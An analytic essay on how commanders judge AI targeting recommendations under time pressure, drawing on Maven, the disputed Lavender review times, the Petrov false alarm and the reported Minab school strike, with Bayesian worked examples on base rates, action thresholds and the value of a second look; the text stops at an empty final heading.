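# Giving commanders the information they need to judge AI recommendations in little time

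## What is an AI-assisted command decision, and how long do people get to make it?

An AI-assisted command decision is a military decision in which software assesses a situation or proposes an action, and an officer accepts or rejects its recommendation. Such software, usually called a decision-support system, might label a radar contact "hostile", identify a missile launcher in a satellite image, or rank the artillery units that could fire on the launcher. Each of these outputs is a recommendation that the officer can refuse. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, select and attack a target without a further human decision.

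Several armed forces already use such systems in combat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists the Maven Smart System in the United States, Delta in Ukraine, and Gospel and Lavender in Israel. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) lists decisions that the technology now affects, including which targets to select, what force to use against them, and how much weight to give likely civilian harm. A commander has formal authority over those decisions. An operator runs the system and may have delegated authority, for instance in air defence, where there may be no time to ask the commander.

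AI decision-support systems do more than recommend. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines them by six functions.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Gathers and connects data of many kinds, nearly in real time | Drone video, position reports and weather data enter one store |
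| Generate | Produces assessments suited to one user's role | A corps artillery officer gets the likely threats, their priority and the units best able to engage them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A watch officer sets up a screen for one assigned task |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | After human approval, Maven sends target data and fire orders to artillery units |
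| Share | Opens the common store to other authorised users | The software filters a report by classification before an ally receives it |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Maven reads the state of the guns from the army's artillery-control system |

The "generate" function produces the recommendation, but the "automate" function makes the approval matter more because it removes manual steps between the decision and its execution. Those steps are slow and can introduce copying errors, but they also show the target to one more person who might notice that something is wrong.

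### The path of one recommendation

The US military can use the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir, to look for a missile launcher parked under trees. The system puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports 179 data sources for the system's 2024 deployment at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, and more since then. Computer-vision models search the imagery, and when a model finds something that resembles a launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen.

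An analyst then checks the label against the picture and confirms or rejects it. This check matters because the models make mistakes. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's rate was lower in landscapes other than the deserts that dominate its training data. These figures are older, and CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no new test score.

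Next, an operator turns the confirmed detection into a proposed target. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes the presenter at the Pentagon's public demonstration describing the steps as "left click, right click, left click". The software proposes and ranks aircraft or guns that could hit the launcher, and the operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. At this stage the operator sees the launcher as a point on a map, with friendly forces around it and a list of options beside it.

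The request then goes up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco writes that after finding a potential target, soldiers have to identify it, locate it, filter out everything that is not a lawful and valid target, prioritize the rest and assign each one to a firing unit before anyone fires. Maven can tailor its display to the user's role and security clearance, so the commander who approves the strike may not see what the analyst saw. Probasco left out details of the system, which is in operational use, and her account does not establish how much of an analyst's doubt about the launcher is passed up with the request. After the commander approves the strike, the software sends the target information and the fire order to the artillery. Analysts then examine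 the damage.

### Terms for the human side

How sound a commander's approval is depends on what he or she understands when the request arrives. Situation awareness means perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. An air-defence operator has it when she has noticed a fast contact, recognised its course as an attack run and worked out that it will be in range in two minutes. Workload is how much of a person's attention and memory a task takes up. The same contact is harder to judge when there are nine others on the screen and people are talking on two radio channels.

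Automation bias takes two forms, which Kahn and colleagues adopt from earlier research. An error of commission is acting on wrong machine advice, as when an operator fires on a friendly aircraft because the display marks it as hostile. An error of omission is missing something because the machine gave no alert, as when an operator overlooks an incoming drone that the system didn't flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting machine advice that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, followed their own wrong judgement instead.

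The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. For example, an officer should accept the label "hostile" for an incoming missile but reject it for an aircraft that is keeping to an airline's timetable. The officer does not know at the moment of decision whether the system is right, so a rule of trusting it more, or less, only trades one kind of error for the other.

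### How much time is left

Much of the time Maven saves used to go into gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led the Pentagon's Project Maven from its founding in 2017, recalled in an interview quoted by CSIS that staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. People moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Software that removes this labour could leave more time for judgement if the headquarters uses the saved hours to check each target rather than to find more targets.

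The best-known measure of how much AI reduces the staff needed for targeting comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. According to Probasco, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This compares staff numbers rather than time, although Kahn and colleagues restate it as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target. Army leaders also set themselves a goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting the targets that soldiers dismiss as well as those they choose. One person making those decisions in turn would have 3.6 seconds for each, while 20 people working in parallel, each deciding alone, would have 72 seconds per decision.

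Other decisions take far longer. The planning cycle for air strikes still takes 72 hours by doctrine, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe it, and three or four days can pass between a headquarters' guidance and the strike. A staff working through a list of buildings usually has as long as its own commanders choose to give it, whereas a ship under missile attack has only the seconds before the missile arrives.

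From the end of February 2026, the United States used Maven in combat on an unprecedented scale in the war against Iran, which it calls Operation Epic Fury. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools can turn processes of hours or even days "into seconds". In the longer statement broadcast by Democracy Now!, he also said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets and to compress targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He also wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours", so the seconds presumably refer to particular steps rather than the whole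 process. He gave no figure for how long an officer spends on an approval.

Journalists and analysts have published daily target counts, but these do not show how long anyone had to make a decision. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before it. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but staffs can prepare targets long before a war, and several officers can approve strikes at once. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, gives a higher figure, but for targets processed rather than struck. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays her account that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before engineers added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The larger number may rest on a single source, because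 CSIS traces a fivefold gain in speed from language models to one anonymous official in Manson's book. Manson also said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the pace of the first day's strikes "doesn't have to be because of AI".

She describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it and began clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen. He saw little to explain why the system had flagged them. This is one second-hand account, and it does not establish that he accepted bad targets. If the recommendations were sound, accepting them quickly was efficient. But the account suggests that he could no longer have told sound recommendations from bad ones. A system's good record makes this habit more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which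 reported more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

In remarks that accompany the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues more broadly that people are prone to accept AI recommendations without corroborating them. Khlaaf, whose research group is critical of the AI industry, adds that a targeting system is a chain of algorithms, each feeding its flaws into the next. Arithmetic supports this concern, since if four algorithms in a row are each right 95% of the time and fail independently, all four are right in only about 81% of cases. Neither Manson's anecdote nor Khlaaf's general statement measures how often officers in the field skip corroboration.

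### The disputed twenty seconds

The most quoted figure for time per decision comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by the AI system Lavender before authorising a strike. Lavender proposes people as targets, while another system, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports that Lavender's database at one point identified 37,000 potential targets. It also describes a two-stage review in which an analyst judges whether a proposal qualifies as a target and a more senior intelligence officer can then confirm the strike.

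Kahn and colleagues, citing a later article by Dwoskin (2024), write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". On this account, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept under their rules of engagement. The footnote is brief and sets the wider controversy aside, so it weakens the 20-second figure without providing another. Reviewers needed more time if Abraham's sources are right, but if the later account is right, even a reviewer with an hour could have approved a doubtful target, because the rules allowed that much doubt.

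Abraham's article reappeared in the record of a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. The hearing came some months after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, drew attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. They warned that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's (2026) summary in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. No Pentagon official was on the list, so the hearing presented the critics' case without a reply from the people who run the system.

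Cooper's assurance and the witnesses' warning can both be true. An officer may make every final decision and still lack the information needed to tell a sound recommendation from a bad one. Supplying that information poses two problems. The first is choosing, from everything that 179 data feeds and a staff of analysts could provide, the few facts that bear on whether to approve the recommendation. The second is conveying those facts in the time available, in a form the commander can take in while also attending to other work.

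## What does a commander need to know to judge a recommendation?

Three bodies of work answered parts of this question before AI recommendations reached military headquarters. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, analyse tasks to learn what the people doing them need to notice. Under military doctrine, commanders are expected to name in advance the information their decisions depend on. The law of armed conflict sets out what an attacker must check before and during an attack. Together, these sources give eight things a commander needs to know: the situation; the grounds for the recommendation; how old the data is, where it came from and what has happened to it since; how reliable the system is in these conditions; the alternatives; the consequences; what is unknown; and the time left.

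### What the task demands

In 1995 Mica Endsley published the best-known model of situation awareness. Its three levels, perception, comprehension and projection, require different information. An air-defence operator perceives a contact's altitude, speed and course. To comprehend them, she needs something to compare them with, such as the airline routes that cross the area. To project, she needs to know how soon the contact could release a weapon. A display can give her accurate readings and still leave her to compare them with the routes and calculate the time in her head.

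Members of the USS Vincennes crew reported that an Iranian airliner was descending, although the ship's recordings show that it was climbing. The display showed only the current altitude, so anyone who wanted the trend had to compare successive readings as the aircraft approached.

Endsley's method for finding out what a job requires is goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews experienced people about their goals, divides each goal into subgoals, lists the decisions that each subgoal involves, and asks what the person would ideally want to know for each decision. Suppose the goal is to protect a ship from air attack. One subgoal is to identify each contact, and one decision under it is whether a contact is hostile. For that decision, an officer might want to know the contact's altitude (perception), how far it has strayed from the airline route (comprehension) and when it will come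 within range (projection). The analyst asks about the ideal because officers otherwise tend to describe the screens they already have and leave out any information those screens don't show.

Most errors in situation awareness seem to occur at the lowest level, perception. In a 1996 study of aviation incident reports, Jones and Endsley traced about three-quarters of the errors to a failure to perceive information and most of the rest to a failure to understand it. The reports were voluntary, so the study could not count errors that pilots never noticed. Goal-directed task analysis deliberately covers only information that changes during the task. It leaves out standing knowledge, such as procedures or how an enemy usually behaves, which trained people are supposed to have already.

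### What doctrine adds

US joint doctrine defines a "commander's critical information requirement" as information that the commander has identified as critical to a timely decision. Some of these requirements concern the enemy and the surroundings, and others concern the commander's own forces. A commander holding a reserve behind a river might need to know whether the enemy has brought up bridging equipment and whether the reserve has enough fuel to reach the crossing. These questions count as critical requirements only if the answers could change what the commander does with the reserve. Staffs also set a latest time at which an answer is still useful, because news of the bridging equipment doesn't help once the reserve can no longer reach the crossing before the enemy.

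Doctrine therefore supplies a test that task analysis lacks, since long interviews with experts tend to produce long lists. But doctrine sorts information into enemy, surroundings and friendly forces, and decision-support software fits awkwardly into these categories. A commander could have every requirement answered and still not know how often the software mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher. A staff could report the state of the software as information about its own forces, as it does a broken radar, but only if somebody thinks to ask for it.

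### What the law requires an attacker to know

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. If there is doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian.

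These duties require specific knowledge. An officer can't verify a target without knowing where its label came from, or weigh the harm without knowing who is likely to be there. The duty to cancel requires that new information can reach the commander after approval, while someone can still stop the weapon. The word "feasible" makes the required amount of checking depend on circumstances, so an officer with seconds to act has to check less than a staff with weeks. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets.

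Courts judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time, without hindsight. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, the general whose forces shelled Sarajevo, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in his position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. "Well-informed" matters because if courts considered only what the commander happened to know, his headquarters would have a reason to tell him little. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after targeting staff had assigned the wrong address to a Yugoslav arms agency, and databases still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency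 had given them wrong information. On that reasoning, a commander who relies on a bad database is protected unless he had some cause to question it.

AI recommendations make this problem worse because a commander can rarely see how the software reached its result. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study written for Danish defence policy, recommends giving commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further in its observations at the front of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. It considers that an officer who relies solely on one system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. It also holds that users should be able to challenge an output and cross-check it against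 another source, and have time to do both. States don't have to adopt this reading of the law.

The closest thing to a legal rule on interfaces is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Its January 2023 edition requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are modest, since an operator may learn from the status display that a classifier is running normally without learning how often it is wrong. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it is debatable how far it applies to a headquarters platform such as Maven, which proposes targets but is not itself a weapon.

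### The eight items

In the example of the launcher under the trees, the state of the situation includes the launcher and whatever surrounds it, such as a village 300 metres away, a friendly patrol moving up the road, and other targets that the same guns are needed for. An officer who doesn't know the state of the situation can identify the launcher correctly and still fire on the patrol.

The grounds are the evidence that led to the label. An analyst may have seen the launch rails in a photograph, or the software may have matched a long shape to its training images. The ICRC gives as an example a system that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery in the same message. Several judgements that different people used to make separately have merged there, and the officer can only approve the whole or reject it. An officer who lacks the grounds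 has no way to notice that a suspicious feature has an innocent explanation. (Whether showing a machine's reasons actually improves decisions is a separate question, and an experimental one.)

The officer needs to know the information's age and provenance, meaning who collected it and when, and what has happened to it since. Age should be counted from the date of observation, because a report written this morning may rest on a photograph taken last week, and the launcher may have driven away since then. Provenance also protects against double counting. A drone crew's sighting that reaches headquarters through two channels looks like two independent confirmations unless the officer can trace both reports to that crew.

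A system's average accuracy can mislead an officer who needs to know how reliable it is in the conditions at hand. Maven's older test result of about 60% is an overall figure. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports a rate below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. An officer who knew only the average would trust detections made in a snowstorm at least twice as much as they deserved. The officer needs the accuracy for this kind of object, seen by this sensor, in this weather, against an enemy who may be using decoys, and often nobody has measured it.

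"Alternatives" covers other explanations as well as other actions. The long shape might be a launcher, a decoy or a timber lorry. The commander might strike now, send a drone for a closer look, use a smaller weapon or wait until the vehicle leaves the village. If the screen shows only one interpretation and one action, the commander can end up choosing between that strike and doing nothing, even though the law may require a less harmful option.

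A commander needs to know the consequences of acting and of holding back, both if the recommendation is right and if it is wrong. A 70% chance that the vehicle is a launcher may be enough reason to send a drone but not to shell a village street. An officer who considers only how likely the label is to be correct would treat these two decisions the same way.

Officers can easily misread "No civilians seen". It may mean that a drone watched the site for six hours and saw nobody, or that no drone was available. If the display does not distinguish the two, an unexamined site looks like an empty one. A statement of what is unknown should therefore list the checks that nobody has made as well as the doubts that remain after checking. Officers need this statement to apply the legal presumption about schools, because they will not apply the presumption if they don't know there is anything to doubt.

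Finally, a commander needs to know how much time is left and the reason for the deadline. Officers who misjudge the time can rush a decision that could have waited or lose the chance to act. The reason matters because some deadlines can be moved. The enemy sets the deadline if the launcher's crew may fire in ten minutes, but a headquarters that has set itself a quota of targets to approve by evening can extend it. The ICRC notes that armies already recognise "tactical patience", the deliberate slowing of an operation, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

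### Petrov's five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

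Petrov explained his reasons in interviews years later. He thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. A warning of five launches was therefore improbable in a real attack and much less surprising from a faulty system. He knew the system was new and thought the authorities had rushed it into service. Other operators had not seen any missiles, and the ground radars could not confirm or refute the warning until any missiles rose above the horizon.

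Most of what Petrov relied on fits the list. He had an alternative explanation, he knew what the radars could not yet detect, and he distrusted the system's stated reliability. A better display could have given him some of this information. But nobody could have shown him the system's error rate in that night's conditions, because the designers had not foreseen the effect of the sunlight. His most important knowledge, of what a nuclear first strike would look like, did not come from a sensor. Endsley's method leaves out this kind of standing knowledge.

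Petrov's reasoning was also less secure than its fame suggests. A small attack aimed at the Soviet leadership would have looked much like the false alarm, and he would have dismissed it on the same grounds. He later put his chances of being right at about even. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation whatever he reported. Petrov used context to overrule a machine correctly, but officers also overrule machines wrongly, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

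### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported at least 175 deaths.

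The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials considered the inquiry nearly complete and planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, though a spokesman said it was still ongoing. Everything known about its findings comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

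Their accounts agree about the main fault in the target data. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility. Commercial satellite pictures showed a dividing wall and separate entrances by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted buildings a year later. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a tool that was not linked to the targeting database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, staff reviewed the building several times and nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

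The New York Times reported that targeting officials had relied on imagery about seven years old, and The Free Press Journal adds that it did not show the school. But imagery of that age would date from around 2019, when the football field was already visible in commercial images. Either the imagery was older than reported, or the people reading it failed to recognise what they saw. A date on the screen might have exposed the first problem, a failure of perception, but would not have fixed the second, a failure of comprehension.

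Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a second site. The mission held that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as Article 57 requires, and that this "went beyond negligence". Its findings are not binding, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports.

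According to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, AI played a part in the choice of the school, but how large a part is unknown. They said that the Minab site passed through Maven and was among the recommended targets for the first day. Nobody has disclosed whether a model selected or ranked the school, what the software displayed about it, or what the approving officer saw. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. An analysis in Lawfare blamed a deeply flawed process for selecting targets rather than the use of AI in it. Sources later told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigators counted over-reliance on AI among several causes, and that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding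 faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

These accounts are compatible. If the officials are right, the staff misunderstood which checks the software made, so their knowledge of its reliability was incomplete even if every algorithm worked as designed. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites one person familiar with the matter who said these functions had already caught some anomalies.

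Several of the eight items could have stopped the strike. The age of the label and the imagery would have given a reviewer reason to order a new picture, even without the lost note of 2019. So would a line stating that nobody had recently checked who used the site. If the answer to that question had left any doubt, the legal presumption would have applied. An explanation of the grounds would probably not have helped, because "listed as a Guard Corps facility" looks like a good reason. Bloomberg reported that the investigators found the people involved were highly confident in that listing.

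A warning based only on the data's age might not have singled out the school, however. The Decoder reports that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If much of the Iranian list was that old, the warning would have appeared beside a large share of the first day's targets, and reviewers might have learned to ignore it. A warning that the data was old and that newer pictures showed a playground would have been rarer and far more useful, but the software would have needed access to those pictures.

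People could also have supplied the information missing from the database. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of its specialists reviewed the site, though the rules did not require them to. It is also unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. Time was short because the administration had ordered an overwhelming opening attack. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing targets planned in advance is different from rushing in an emergency, especially when a state launches the operation by choice. Because a school building does not move, a commander who asked what would be lost by striking it a day later would have had time for another look.

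### Whether a fixed list can work

Under doctrine, commanders set their critical information requirements for each operation and change them as it unfolds, because a question that matters at a river crossing is irrelevant in a port. A single fixed list may therefore not suit every operation, but the law imposes the same duties everywhere. Keeping the same headings and varying the content beneath them with the decision can meet both the doctrinal and the legal requirements, as in this illustration.

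| Item | Fast contact approaching a ship | Building on a list of planned targets |
|---|---|---|
| State of the situation | Course, speed, altitude trend, other aircraft nearby | Present use of the site, people and buildings around it |
| Grounds | Flight profile, no reply from a transponder | Database label, imagery, intercepted messages |
| Age and provenance | Seconds since the last radar return, and from which ship | Date and origin of the label and of each image |
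| Reliability in these conditions | Error rate under jamming or in heavy seas | Error rate for this type of site, and whether the software looks for stale records |
| Alternatives | An airliner off its route; a radio warning or decoys | A converted building; a later strike or another target |
| Consequences | Loss of the ship, or of an airliner | Civilian deaths, set against the gain from this target |
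| What is unknown | Whether the aircraft heard the warning | Whether anyone has looked at the site this year |
| Time left | Seconds until the last effective shot | Days, unless a commander sets an earlier date |

Studies of surgical checklists give some evidence of how much a standard list can help. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals around the world after they introduced a checklist. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues found that in 101 Ontario hospitals the rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. The Ontario hospitals started from a lower death rate, and staff there may have filled in the form without having the conversation it was meant to prompt. Neither study concerns officers or AI, but their different results suggest that a list helps little if people only fill it in.

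The same could easily happen in a targeting cell. Before the strike on Minab, a conscientious clerk could have entered "Guard Corps facility" under grounds and "high" under confidence. A heading is harder to fill in mechanically when it requires a date, a name or a check that somebody has failed to make. No set of headings would have included Petrov's thought about how a nuclear war begins, so an officer also needs permission to raise a point that the form does not cover. The form can also become too long. Staffs tend to add a heading after every accident, and an officer facing an incoming missile does not have time to read even eight answers.

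## Which facts are worth the seconds they cost?

When time is short, somebody has to decide which of the eight items an officer sees first. According to decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, a fact belongs on the screen if learning it could improve the choice enough to outweigh the harm from the delay. The search for missile launchers can illustrate the arithmetic this test requires.

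In this invented example, the software flags 90% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles. Launchers make up 30% of the vehicles it examines on a forest track near a missile base and 2% of those on a main road. These last two percentages are base rates, the share of all examined cases that are what the system is looking for.

### How often a flag is right

Of every 1,000 vehicles on the forest track, 300 are launchers. The software flags 270 of them, along with 35 of the 700 other vehicles, so 270 of its 305 flags are right, or about 89%. Of every 1,000 vehicles on the main road, only 20 are launchers. The software flags 18 of them and 49 of the 980 others, so only 18 of 67 flags are right, or about 27%. Bayes' rule expresses the same count as a formula. If b is the base rate, h the share of launchers that the software flags and f the share of other vehicles that it flags, then:

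chance that a flag is right = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The software works equally well on both roads, and the two pictures could look identical. An officer who knew only its test scores could not tell that a flag on the track deserves three times as much trust.

The US Army faced this problem in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot air-defence system's performance in that war. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had recognised every missile and mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones, and the label "missile" would have been right 18% of the time. Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. The Army had trained operators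 to trust the largely automatic software. The board thought this automation necessary for heavy missile attacks, when missiles are common, but recommended more human control. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army has since stopped using Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly fire.

The ratio of flights to missiles exaggerates the difficulty, though, because an operator seldom judges a random flight. Far fewer contacts fall steeply at several times the speed of sound, and most of those may be missiles. The useful base rate is the share of missiles among similar contacts in that place on that day. But if the software used the contact's speed to label it, an operator who also uses speed to choose the base rate has counted the same evidence twice.

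Commanders can raise the base rate by choosing where to look. In *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002) considered how the US Air Force might find Chinese mobile launchers among millions of civilian vehicles. They proposed radar software that would discard every vehicle without a launcher's dimensions and take detailed images only of the rest, so that launchers made up a larger share of the remaining vehicles at each stage. They also wanted analysts to work out before a battle where the enemy was likely to deploy. In the example, that would mean searching the forest track instead of the main road.

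### When a strike is better than holding fire

A flag that is right 89% of the time sounds good enough to act on, but that depends on what each mistake costs. Let W be the harm of striking a vehicle that is not a launcher, and M the harm of leaving a real launcher alone. (If a correct strike would also hurt bystanders, subtract that harm from M.) If p is the chance that the vehicle is a launcher, a strike has an expected harm of (1 − p)W, and holding fire has an expected harm of pM. The strike is better when (1 − p)W is smaller than pM. Rearranging this gives the action threshold, the probability of being right above which acting is better than holding back:

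p* = W / (W + M)

If a wrong strike and a missed launcher are equally bad, the threshold for striking is 50%. If the commander considers a wrong strike nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and she should hold fire on both roads, though the decision is close on the track.

In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines an armed drone that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Without improving the recognition software, a commander could make the drone more acceptable to use by sending it out only at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are parked. Flying at night lowers W, and avoiding schools raises the base rate. If the drone meets equal numbers of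 buses and armoured vehicles, about 91% of the objects it identifies as targets will be armoured vehicles. If it meets twenty buses for each armoured vehicle, the figure is 33%.

Vick and colleagues' plans for two kinds of war differ in a similar way. For a conflict like Kosovo, where NATO was fighting to stop the persecution of civilians, they had a small drone send close-up pictures before anyone approved a strike. For a war with China, they expected looser rules of engagement and thought extra visual checks would probably be unnecessary. A missed ballistic missile can also do far more damage than a missed tank, which would further lower the threshold for approving a strike.

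### What a second look is worth

Before deciding, the commander could send a drone for a closer look. Suppose its crew confirm 90% of real launchers and wrongly confirm 9% of other vehicles. The value of information is how much a further fact, such as the crew's report, is expected to improve the decision, before subtracting any harm from the delay.

On the forest track, a commander without the drone holds fire on all 305 flagged vehicles and misses 270 launchers, which causes a harm of 270M. With the drone, she strikes the vehicles its crew confirm, which are 243 launchers and about three others. The 27 launchers she still misses cause a harm of 27M, and the wrong strikes add about 28M. The total harm falls from 270M to about 55M, or by about 0.70M per flagged vehicle.

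On the main road, the same look is not useful because the commander will hold fire whatever the crew report. A confirmation tells her a great deal about the vehicle, raising the chance that it is a launcher from 27% to 79%, but that is still below the 90% she needs to fire. A failure to confirm lowers the chance.

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, ordering a test and doing neither. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is between them. For the drone's look, the thresholds are about 47% and 99% if looking has no downside. Working backwards through Bayes' rule converts these thresholds into base rates.

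| Launchers as a share of vehicles on the road | Best choice on the flag alone | Best choice after a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 5% | Hold fire | Hold fire, whatever the crew report |
| About 5% to 33% | Hold fire | Strike if the crew confirm |
| About 33% to 82% | Strike | Hold fire if the crew do not confirm |
| Over about 82% | Strike | Strike, whatever the crew report |

Delay has different effects in the two middle rows. On the forest track the commander would have held fire anyway, so waiting for the drone can't lose her a strike she would otherwise have made. If there is an even chance that the vehicle will drive off first, the look is worth half as much, about 0.35M, which may still justify using the drone and her attention. On a road where half the vehicles are launchers, a flag is right about 95% of the time, and she would strike at once. A look there would be worth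 about 0.34M if the vehicle stayed, because it would prevent most of the wrong strikes. But she would miss any launcher that left while she waited, and she could have hit it by striking at once. If the chance of the vehicle leaving is above about 42%, waiting does more harm than good.

Valuing facts one at a time can also mislead. Either of two independent confirmations on the main road would be worth nothing alone, but together they would be worth about 0.16M, because they would raise the chance of a launcher from 27% to 97%, enough for a strike. Reports from two crews looking at the same decoy would not be independent.

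### What can stay off the first screen

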